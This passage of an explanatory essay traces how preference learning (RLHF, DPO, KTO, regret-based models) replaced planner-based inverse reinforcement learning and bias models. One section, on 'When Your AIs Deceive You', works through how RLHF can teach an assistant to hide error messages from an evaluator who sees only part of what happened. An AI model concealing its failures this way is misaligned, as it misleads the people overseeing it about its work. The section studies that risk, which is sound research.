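Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, went further and questioned whether a system that only has to imitate needs to learn a reward. They proved that inferring a reward and then training a policy on it is equivalent to finding a policy that visits each state and takes each action there as often as the expert does. Their method tries to match those frequencies directly. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner receives reward for actions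 that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Each round makes one small update to the discriminator and one to the policy.

The method nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert, while direct copying of the expert's actions never got above 60% of the expert's performance. A copied policy makes small errors that lead it into situations the expert never showed, where it makes larger errors.

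Training took about as much practice in the simulator as training the expert by ordinary reinforcement learning had. This was roughly one full training run, whereas the older approach needed a full run for each candidate reward.

But when the learner succeeds, the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart and gives every action a probability of one half, which contains no information about what the expert wanted. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed how to avoid this. If the discriminator has the form

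$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}$$

then adversarial training is mathematically the same as guided cost learning, and $R$ survives as a usable reward.

None of these methods models bias. They treat departures from the best behavior as noise, or simply copy them.

### Two walks and two sums

Maximum entropy methods need $Z$ because the person could have chosen any route. If somebody shows the person just two routes and asks which is better, the sum has only two terms:

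$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[R(A) - R(B)]}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. $R(A)$ is the sum of the rewards along $A$, and $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers $A$ to $B$.

In the T-maze, walk $A$ goes from square 6 to the library, and walk $B$ goes from square 6 to the café. Both take three moves, and each move subtracts 1 from the total reward. One candidate reward gives 4 for reaching the library and 1 for reaching the café. The other swaps these numbers.

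| Candidate | $R(A)$ | $R(B)$ | Probability of preferring $A$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Library worth 4, café worth 1 | −3 + 4 = 1 | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0.95 |
| Library worth 1, café worth 4 | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 + 4 = 1 | 0.05 |

If the person prefers $A$ and the observer began with even odds, the first candidate now has a probability of 0.95. The observer didn't need to run value iteration, or to know where the walls are or whether either walk was the best available.

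The time saved grows with the size of the world. In the earlier calculation, planning for ten million agents took fifteen minutes on the bare 14-by-14 grid and 29 years after adding twenty yes-or-no facts. Scoring ten million candidate rewards on two 40-step walks takes 80 additions per candidate, or less than a second in total, with or without the added facts.

But some of this work shifts to the person. Each comparison has two possible answers, so it can at best halve the list of candidates. Picking out one candidate from ten million therefore takes at least 24 comparisons, even if the person never makes a mistake.

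The formula also assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards in it. Suppose one clip shows a move right from square 3, the other shows a move left, and the person wants to get to the library. Each move has a reward of −1, so the formula predicts even odds. A real person would probably prefer the clip that moves toward the library. Adding the value of the square where each clip ends (−1 for square 4 and −3 for square 2) raises the predicted probability of that choice to 0.88, but those values come from value iteration, so the method needs a planner again.

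### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this likelihood to train neural networks on tasks far larger than a gridworld. Their system runs three processes at once:

1. An agent acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning improves its policy under the current reward estimate.
2. The system selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person picks the better one, calls them equal or says they can't compare them.
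3. Gradient descent adjusts a reward network to make the person's answers more probable.

The system trains several reward networks and has a person compare the clips on which the networks' predictions differ most. It also assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
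| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Generally close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most, and as good as the true score or better on some |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Mostly learned |

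The contractors took three to five seconds per answer. For an Atari game, this came to about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Training the agent took about a day and $25 of computing. If the system had needed a fully trained agent to score each candidate reward, even a hundred candidates would have cost $2,500 and taken more than three months on one machine.

When trained on human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because very short clips of that game are confusing. A Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, and this led to endless rallies. The policy therefore has to keep producing new clips for people to judge, even though a reward's score never depends on the policy.

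In the driving game Enduro, people judging clips of play gave credit for any progress toward passing a car, and the agent trained on their judgments beat one trained on the real score. This suggests the reward network learned some of what people expected to happen after the clip. Learning these expectations made training easier, but it also means the learned reward mixes what people want with their guesses about how to get it.

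### Five minutes or ten hours

The clearest measurement of how much computation the planner requires comes from Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They used MCMC to infer a full posterior over reward functions for Atari games, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but their likelihood scored each candidate reward function by whether it ranked recorded games correctly.

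They used 12 recordings of imperfect play, which give 66 pairs. A neural network, trained beforehand, summarized every frame in 64 numbers, and the reward was a weighted sum of these. Since the network stayed fixed, the computer could add up each recording's features once and store the totals $\Phi_\tau$. The total reward of a recording is then

$$R(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi_\tau$$

Scoring a new set of weights $w$ takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and then a check against the 66 rankings.

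| Method | Hardware | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference likelihood, 100,000 samples | Laptop processor | About 5 minutes |
| Standard Bayesian method, 1 sample | High-end GPU | More than 10 hours |

That is about 3 milliseconds per sample, or 12 million times faster than ten hours per sample. At ten hours each, 100,000 samples would take 114 years.

The ratio makes the planner look somewhat worse than it is. The five minutes exclude training the feature network, and part of the speed comes from keeping that network fixed. The ten hours assume that every sample needs a newly trained agent, but PolicyWalk restarts from its previous policy. Still, no plausible correction comes close to a factor of 12 million.

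Brown and colleagues then trained agents on the average inferred reward, and in all five games these agents outscored the best recording. In Breakout, the best recording had a score of 32 and the agent averaged 391.

Having many sampled rewards helped an observer see when a prediction was unreliable. In the shooting game Beam Rider, an agent that did nothing had a predicted return of 103 under the average reward, compared with 58 for the best of four agents that played. Its true score was 0, but its predicted return varied widely across the sampled rewards, and the lowest 5% of predictions were below −1,557. This measure of uncertainty is one of the attractions of Bayesian inverse planning, and here the observer got it without solving a planning problem during inference.

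The method can use human rankings, but the rankings in the Atari experiments came from the true game scores. The experiments measure computation and provide little evidence about how well the method works when people judge badly.

### Language models

The same likelihood works for text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow written instructions. People compared outputs for the same prompt, and the resulting model, InstructGPT, produced answers that they found more appropriate. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the other one, the reward model $r$ predicts

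$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]}}$$

Scoring the reward model on one comparison requires running it on two texts. A maximum entropy model of a person *writing* an answer would require summing over every answer they might have written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 pieces.

The reward model only scores answers, so a second stage trains the language model to produce answers that score well. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), RLHF uses the reward model to train both a policy, which is the language model itself, and a value function, which estimates future reward. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the original model.

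*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed this second stage. The method, DPO, starts from a known formula for the best policy under a given reward and penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is again a sum over all possible answers, so nobody can compute it. But the formula can be turned around to give the reward:

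$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is a prediction that depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to the two answers:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left( \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

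with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $\lambda = 1$, a model that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other predicts the person's choice with probability 0.8. Training raises this probability across all the comparisons. Bajgar and colleagues used a similar reversal in ValueWalk.

DPO therefore drops the separate reward model, the value function and the reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that it makes training much simpler and more stable. In the original experiments, it matched or outperformed existing RLHF methods. The paper leaves open how well a policy trained this way handles unfamiliar situations compared with one trained on an explicit reward.

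Comparisons were still a standard source of training data in 2026, when Horter and colleagues criticized the fixed $\beta$ in RLHF. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks where a program can check the answer. Those tasks involve no human judgment to model, so training on them isn't value learning in the sense of inverse planning.

### Where the planning went

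Except for DPO, all of these methods still involve reinforcement learning or some other search for a good policy, which can take far more computation than fitting the reward. But an observer learning from comparisons can consider any number of candidate rewards with only one policy training run, either at the end or alongside the reward fitting, instead of planning again for each candidate.

| Method | To score or adjust a reward | To get a policy |
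| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Solve or update a plan for each candidate | Included |
| Maximum entropy | A backward and a forward pass at each step | Included |
| Guided cost learning | A few sampled movements | One small improvement per round |
| Adversarial imitation | A few sampled movements, to adjust the discriminator | One small improvement per round |
| Comparisons with a reward model | Two reward sums per comparison | A separate training run |
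| DPO | The probabilities of two answers under two models | Included |

Inverse planning can't simply use the two sums, because its data are observed actions rather than comparisons. In a comparison, whoever asks the question supplies the alternative. But when someone walks to the library, the observer needs a planner to work out what else they could have done and how good it would have been.

But a likelihood without a planner cannot represent biases in planning. Alice went wrong at the donut store because she mispredicted her own later choices, and a formula that adds up the rewards of two finished walks has no term for what she expected to do.

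### Google Maps kept the planner

If researchers turned to comparisons because planning takes so much computation, they should have kept the planner for problems where planning takes little. Route finding is a good test, because roads don't move, turns have predictable results, and computer scientists have had fast algorithms for it since the 1950s.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned from 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states, several hundred times as many states as Ziebart and colleagues had in Pittsburgh. The system runs a planner throughout training. The planner first uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to compute the value of the best route from each state to the destination. It then refines these values with $H$ sweeps of the maximum entropy calculation.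 The simulated driver makes noisy choices for the first $H$ steps and follows the best route after that.

The method reduces to a different older algorithm when $H$ is 0, when it is 1, and when it grows without limit. The last of these is maximum entropy, which takes the most computation. The best setting was $H = 10$, which trained 70% faster than maximum entropy and predicted routes slightly better. The researchers suggest that real drivers may weigh many options nearby and only approximate the rest of the trip. As with the short searches in SIPS, a less thorough planner needed less computation and was possibly more realistic.

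Other savings came from simplifying the road graph, which made training 2.7 times faster, and from training a separate model for each region. The final model had 360 million parameters and still took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It predicted the exact route for 50% of driving trips, compared with 43% for a hand-tuned baseline. In a smaller test in nine cities, the figures for mopeds and other two-wheelers were 56% and 45%.

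The researchers also had a practical reason to learn a reward rather than a policy. A reward needs one number for each connection between roads, whatever the destination, while a policy stored as a table needs a separate set for every destination, or 200 million times as many numbers. Google can store the rewards in a database and answer each request with an ordinary route search.

So a planner can stay in the loop at very large scale if each plan takes little compute, the map is known, and the result justifies more than a year of GPU time. This fits the idea that other methods dropped the planner because it took too much compute. But the system found only one reward function, by gradient descent, and did not consider a list of possible biases, which would have multiplied the work.

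Mistaken assumptions in a planner can also end up in the reward. On one road in Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a gated stretch as private, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used it anyway, so the system assigned that stretch a large positive reward. This correction improves the directions, but it is false as an account of what drivers value, since they have no special preference for that stretch.

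### Reasons other than cost

Comparisons have advantages that would remain even if planning took no computation. Brown and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds, where the Bayesian method with a planner and the preference method were both fast enough to use, and found that the better method depended on the kind of data available. With more than five optimal demonstrations, the Bayesian method clearly beat the preference method, which had to make up its own comparisons by ranking random behavior below the demonstrations. When the demonstrations were imperfect but ranked, the preference method always won, even against a version of the Bayesian method designed to learn from good and bad examples.

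For many tasks, good demonstrations don't exist. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. The first goal Christiano and colleagues listed for their method was to learn such tasks, and the next was to learn from people who aren't experts. A learner that relies on demonstrations also has trouble outperforming the demonstrator, whereas people can rank answers or games they couldn't have produced themselves.

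Comparisons are also easy to collect. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent answers when they compared clips than when they scored them. The designer can choose to ask about cases where the reward model's predictions are uncertain, while someone who watches ordinary behavior has to wait for an informative choice.

Scoring rewards with little compute wasn't enough on its own, either. Guided cost learning and adversarial imitation avoided full planning in 2016, a year before the backflip experiment, but both needed expert demonstrations. People can write good answers for language models to imitate, and OpenAI trained earlier versions of InstructGPT on such demonstrations alone before it added comparisons.

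A comparison can even avoid some biases that inverse planning would have to model. A smoker who wants to quit would probably choose a month without smoking over a month of smoking if asked at a calm moment. That one answer would be better evidence of what the smoker values than thirty days of observed behavior, and the observer wouldn't need to know anything about discounting to interpret it.

What people say can mislead too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of someone who says they want avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. The person may be giving in to temptation, or may have praised the toast to impress their friends. The researchers kept a wide range of rewards between the two conflicting estimates, so that a system could ask before doing anything it couldn't undo. This handles the conflict without a model of either bias, but it doesn't determine which food the person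 prefers.

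## What became of bias models, and how far cost explains it

People also make mistakes when they compare things. They answer carelessly, react more strongly to losses than to gains, and judge events they have only partly seen. Researchers in preference learning have modeled all of these errors, usually with an extra term in the comparison formula that adds little computation. Mistakes in planning, such as the one that leads Alice into the donut store, have mostly disappeared from this work.

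### Careless and loss-averse evaluators

The comparison formula already allows for some carelessness, and an observer can give each evaluator $i$ a separate noise level:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[R(A) - R(B)]\big)$$

If $A$ is better by 1 point, an evaluator with $\beta_i = 2$ picks it with probability 0.88, and one with $\beta_i = 0.2$ picks it with probability 0.55. One answer from the first evaluator therefore provides as much evidence as ten matching answers from the second. Gradient descent can fit these noise levels along with the reward, without a planner. The observer learns only how noisy people are relative to one another, because halving every $\beta_i$ and doubling every reward gives the same probabilities. Noise levels also can't represent a mistake that everyone shares. If all the evaluators favor longer answers, they will agree with one another, and the observer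 will infer that they are reliable and that length is valuable.

Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people evaluate gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome $z$ relative to a reference point $z_0$:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

The numbers are medians from experiments with monetary gambles. They imply that losing \$10 feels about as bad as winning \$25 feels good.

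Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned this idea into a training method for language models. People label single answers as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two. In the notation of *SLIME* (2026), training minimizes

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\,(r - z_0))\big) & \text{for a desirable answer} \\ \lambda_U\; \sigma(\beta\,(r - z_0)) & \text{for an undesirable one} \end{cases}$$

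Here $r$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted on average. The function $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends, so increasing an already large gain or loss has little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues left out prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities, because people never see the full range of answers a model might give.

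KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It is probably closer to widespread practical use than any other bias model, but it doesn't achieve the goal of the 2016 work. Developers choose $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ themselves, often to compensate for having many more examples of one kind than the other, so the method doesn't infer how loss-averse anyone is. It also trains the model to score well by the loss-averse value function, whereas Evans and colleagues wanted to infer the preferences behind biased behavior.

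Chan and colleagues tested an observer who uses a planner to try to account for loss aversion when interpreting a person's behavior. In their randomly generated problems, loss aversion was the only bias that never made a person's behavior more informative than a rational person's.

### Evaluators who miss part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages from the user. Their formula scores what the evaluator saw, $o$, by averaging over everything the evaluator thinks might have happened:

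$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta \Big[\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s) - \sum_{s} B(s \mid o')\, G(s)\Big]\Big)$$

$G(s)$ is the total reward of a sequence of events $s$, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the evaluator gives to that sequence. The agent in the 2016 model had to act on its false beliefs, which required planning over beliefs. An evaluator only judges what has already happened, so an average of $G(s)$ weighted by $B(s \mid o)$ is enough.

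Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a hidden failure −3 and a visible failure −1. The evaluator sees a log with no errors and thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked. The clean log is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.2 to them, so they prefer it to a visible failure 99% of the time. Ordinary RLHF also gives the hidden failure a reward of 4.2, so the assistant learns to hide its errors.

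An observer who knows about the 90% belief avoids this mistake but has only one equation, $0.9x + 0.1y = 4.2$, for two unknowns, the value of success $x$ and the value of a hidden failure $y$. The true values satisfy it, but so do $x = 4$ and $y = 6$, which would make hiding a failure the best outcome. Repeating the comparison doesn't help. Lang and colleagues worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. In some environments none remains, because the way rewards add up over time supplies the missing information.

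In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it three times, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. This version was given the evaluator's beliefs in advance. Supplying them would be difficult with real people, whose beliefs differ and rarely cover every detail of a computer's state.

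### Judging an unfinished walk

When people compare unfinished clips, they also judge what they expect to happen next, as in the example of the two single steps from square 3. Adding the value of the square where each clip ends accounts for this, but calculating that value normally requires value iteration.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, fit the values to the comparisons instead. They score a clip by

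$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $V$ is whatever the evaluator expects to gain after the clip ends, correctly or not. The observer treats $V$ as another unknown and adjusts it together with $r$. Rewards count at every step and $V$ counts only at the end, which helps the observer separate them. If both clips end on the same square, $V$ cancels and the choice depends only on $r$.

The method was tested on two simulated people who both want a robot to go to the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One wrongly believes that the robot can leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two make different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. Bringing the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's range took about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square. Using clips that end on the same square reduced this number. The method therefore needs less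 planning but many more judgments.

This approach could capture part of Alice's mistake. If she judged clips that stop just before the donut store, $V$ would include her false expectation that she will keep walking. But the observer wouldn't learn why she expects this. And if she gave too much weight to rewards early in a clip, that error would end up in $r$.

### Regret needs a planner

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results, this shortfall, or regret, is

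$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big]$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a square to someone who plans perfectly. In the T-maze, stepping right from square 3 toward the library has a regret of −2 − (−1 − 1) = 0, and stepping left has a regret of −2 − (−1 − 3) = 2. The probability of preferring the step right is therefore $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. In one of their examples, a car speeds toward a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher reward so far, but the second has less regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

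Regret also preserves information that the ordinary formula loses. Suppose each move in the T-maze had a reward of +1 instead of −1. Any two clips of equal length would keep the same difference in reward, so the ordinary formula would predict the same choices. But the best behavior would be to wander forever. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret identifies a reward whose best behavior is correct, while preferences based on summed rewards don't always do so.

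Fifty people then watched a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid and made 1,812 comparisons. The regret model gave their actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing (geometric means, converted from the published losses). It also learned good rewards from fewer comparisons. With a lot of data, both models led to near-optimal driving.

The regret model assumes the evaluator knows the best plan, so it allows for less human error than it may seem to. Marklund and Van Roy point out that if an evaluator wrongly believes the robot can pass through the left wall, an observer using the regret model may conclude that the left edge is rewarding in itself.

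Regret also requires planning again for each candidate reward, because $V^*$ changes with the reward. To avoid "expensive repeated evaluation" of these values, Knox and colleagues solved in advance for the best policies under a set of random rewards. They stored how often, on average, each policy would encounter each feature of the map, such as coins or roadblocks. These averages are called successor features. The value of a policy under a new reward is then a weighted sum of its successor features, and the highest value among the stored policies is an estimate of $V^*$.

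In the T-maze, an observer might store one policy for each goal. If the library is worth 4, the café is worth 1, and each move subtracts 1, the two policies are worth 2 and −1 from square 3. The estimate is the higher value, 2. For another reward, the observer only has to repeat the multiplication with the new values. The estimate will be too low if the new reward favors something that no stored policy does.

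### Replacing the planner with a policy

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, judged the existing regret-based algorithms unsuitable for anything much more complex than a gridworld. Their method, CPL, relies on an identity from maximum entropy reinforcement learning:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The optimal advantage $A^*$ is the negative of a single action's regret. The identity lets the observer replace $A^*$ with the logarithm of the action's probability under a policy. With the T-maze probabilities of 0.787 for right and 0.107 for left, and $\alpha = 1$, the chance of preferring the step right is 0.787 / (0.787 + 0.107), which is again 0.88. Training adjusts the policy until it predicts the comparisons, without computing a value.

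On simulated robot tasks with camera images, CPL matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times faster and used a quarter as many parameters. However, it produces a policy with only an implicit reward, and that policy is always optimal for some reward. If the evaluator's judgments contain a systematic mistake, CPL learns the mistake as part of what the person wants.

Ordinary RLHF may be doing something similar by accident. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that if people judge by regret, the usual method learns an approximation of $A^*$. An agent could then choose the highest-scoring action in each state, and planning with the approximation as if it were a reward would waste computation. This fits the Enduro result, where the learned reward seemed to include people's expectations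 about what would happen next.

Researchers have continued to refine these methods. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that CPL wrongly treats regret and optimal advantage as the same. Optimal advantage assumes that the agent acts optimally after a given action, whereas regret should depend on what the agent in the clip would actually do next.

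*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied this corrected definition to text with a method called RePO. An exact calculation would require generating continuations from every intermediate step of an answer. RePO instead uses the rest of the existing answer as its only sample. On a set of mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 65.5% with RePO, 56.7% with DPO and 67.4% with KTO. The preferences came from a synthetic dataset and from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, so these results don't show that regret describes how people judge.

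The choice between regret and summed reward may not matter for complete answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the two models make identical predictions when both clips start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so a developer comparing them can use summed reward, which is simpler.

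The table sorts these models by whether scoring a judgment requires planning.

| Model of the evaluator | Planner needed? | Source of the added numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate noise levels | No | Fitted to the comparisons |
| Loss aversion in KTO | No | Chosen by the developer |
| Beliefs about unseen events | No | Known in advance |
| Expectations about what comes next | No | Fitted to the comparisons |
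| Exact regret | Yes, for every candidate reward | A planner |
| Regret with successor features | Only in advance | Stored policies |
| CPL and RePO | No | The policy in training |

Some of them discount later rewards at a constant rate, but none includes hyperbolic discounting. This is what one would expect if computational cost decided which bias models stayed in use, since hyperbolic discounting changes the plan itself. But temptation matters less when someone compares two finished answers, so developers of language models may have had little reason to include hyperbolic discounting.

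### Faster planners, mostly for goals

If slow inference was the main obstacle, work on biased agents should have resumed once inference became faster. The clearest statement that slow inference held the field back is in Tan Zhi-Xuan's grant proposal, *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, which describes earlier methods of this kind as often "too slow for real-time interaction in complex environments". Tan also blames a lack of accessible software. Grant applicants have a reason to emphasize a problem they have already helped to solve, but the measured speedups of SIPS support the claim about speed.

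Inverse planning did return after 2020, though mainly for other purposes:

| Work | What it infers | Errors it allows for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIPS (2020) | Goals | Plans that stop too early |
| Alanqary and colleagues (2021) | Goals | Short plans, unplanned actions, confused goals |
| Latent inference budgets (2023) | Rewards and planning depth | Limited foresight |
| CLIPS (2024) | Goals, from actions and instructions | Limited search |
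| LIRAS (2025) | Goals, beliefs, rewards and costs | Noise and false beliefs |

The latent inference budget method comes closest to the 2016 project, but it inferred rewards and a bias together only for simulated people. The other papers in Tan's list of key publications include two on language about beliefs and one on learning social norms. Tan's proposal includes plans for a web assistant, video game characters, models of teams and institutions, and software to help groups deliberate. None of its milestones involves recovering preferences from biased behavior. Tan wants AI systems to follow principles that a society can agree on, which is a different aim from working out what one inconsistent person really values.

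This is evidence that computational cost isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't a clean test, because the short searches that make SIPS fast don't help with modeling someone like Beth. Adding Alice would have taken little computation, though, and none of these systems includes her.

### Small tasks and missing answers

In their talk, Evans and colleagues mentioned recommending films, jobs and dating partners as possible applications, and hoped that systems could eventually help people with high-stakes decisions, but their examples involved restaurants on a small map and a favor for a friend. They named tractability as a constraint and scored their agents by enumeration, so computation very likely limited how far they could extend those examples.

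Small tasks alone are weak evidence of this, because researchers use them for other reasons too. Chan and colleagues studied problems with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. Counted as before, planning for all 64 takes under two million operations, or about two milliseconds, for each type and strength of bias, so they could have used much larger problems. They chose exact inference so that approximation errors wouldn't get mixed up with the effects of the bias. Marklund and Van Roy didn't use a planner, and their task still had only 25 squares.

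Chan and colleagues simulated people instead of recruiting them, partly because nobody can determine a real person's rewards without assuming something about that person's biases. A wrong assumption could then go unnoticed, because the bias model and the rewards used to check its results would contain the same mistake.

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the reward. Knox and colleagues taught their participants what each event was worth in dollars, and the experimenters who tested SIPS gave participants their goals. But assigning a reward is a poor way to study temptation, because someone who earns points for steering a van to a café doesn't crave the donuts along the way. Knox and colleagues also excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred to hit a sheep, which was sensible for their purpose but removed some of the most mistaken judgments.

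Like bias models, RLHF has no access to people's true values, yet its use grew anyway. Its developers can check whether people like the results. A bias model is harder to check because it is meant to find cases where people's choices don't reflect what they value. If the observer infers that Alice prefers the café and she keeps eating donuts, her behavior doesn't show whether the inference is correct.

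The impossibility proof raises a related difficulty that no amount of computing can remove, but it appeared in 2017, so it can't explain why the 2016 examples were small. It also applies to methods that became popular anyway. The disappointing results of Shah and colleagues' learned planners are ambiguous evidence about the role of computation. The grids were only 14 by 14 squares, so their size wasn't the problem, but much of the shortfall came from replacing an exact planner with a short network.

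Researchers have documented each of these obstacles, but how much each one influenced their choice of topic is mostly a matter of inference:

| Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Evans and colleagues wanted to keep their models tractable, Tan described earlier methods as too slow, and Knox and colleagues approximated regret to avoid repeated planning | That cost led researchers to stop building bias models |
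| Unidentifiability | Behavior alone can't separate rewards from biases | That this discouraged people from trying |
| Missing ground truth | Chan and colleagues simulated people partly for this reason | That others avoided the subject because of it |
| Different aims | KTO and RePO aim at better answers, and Tan's plans focus on assistance and norms | That few researchers still wanted to find the preferences behind biased choices |

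If planning had taken no computation in 2016, Evans and colleagues could have used a map of a real city and scored millions of agents with many biases at once. They would still have had to write each bias by hand, decide which choices to count as mistakes, and find some way to check the answers. The computation required therefore explains well the size of the maps and the kinds of error that remained in preference learning. It explains less well why researchers did so little with biased agents on small maps, where the computation was already feasible.
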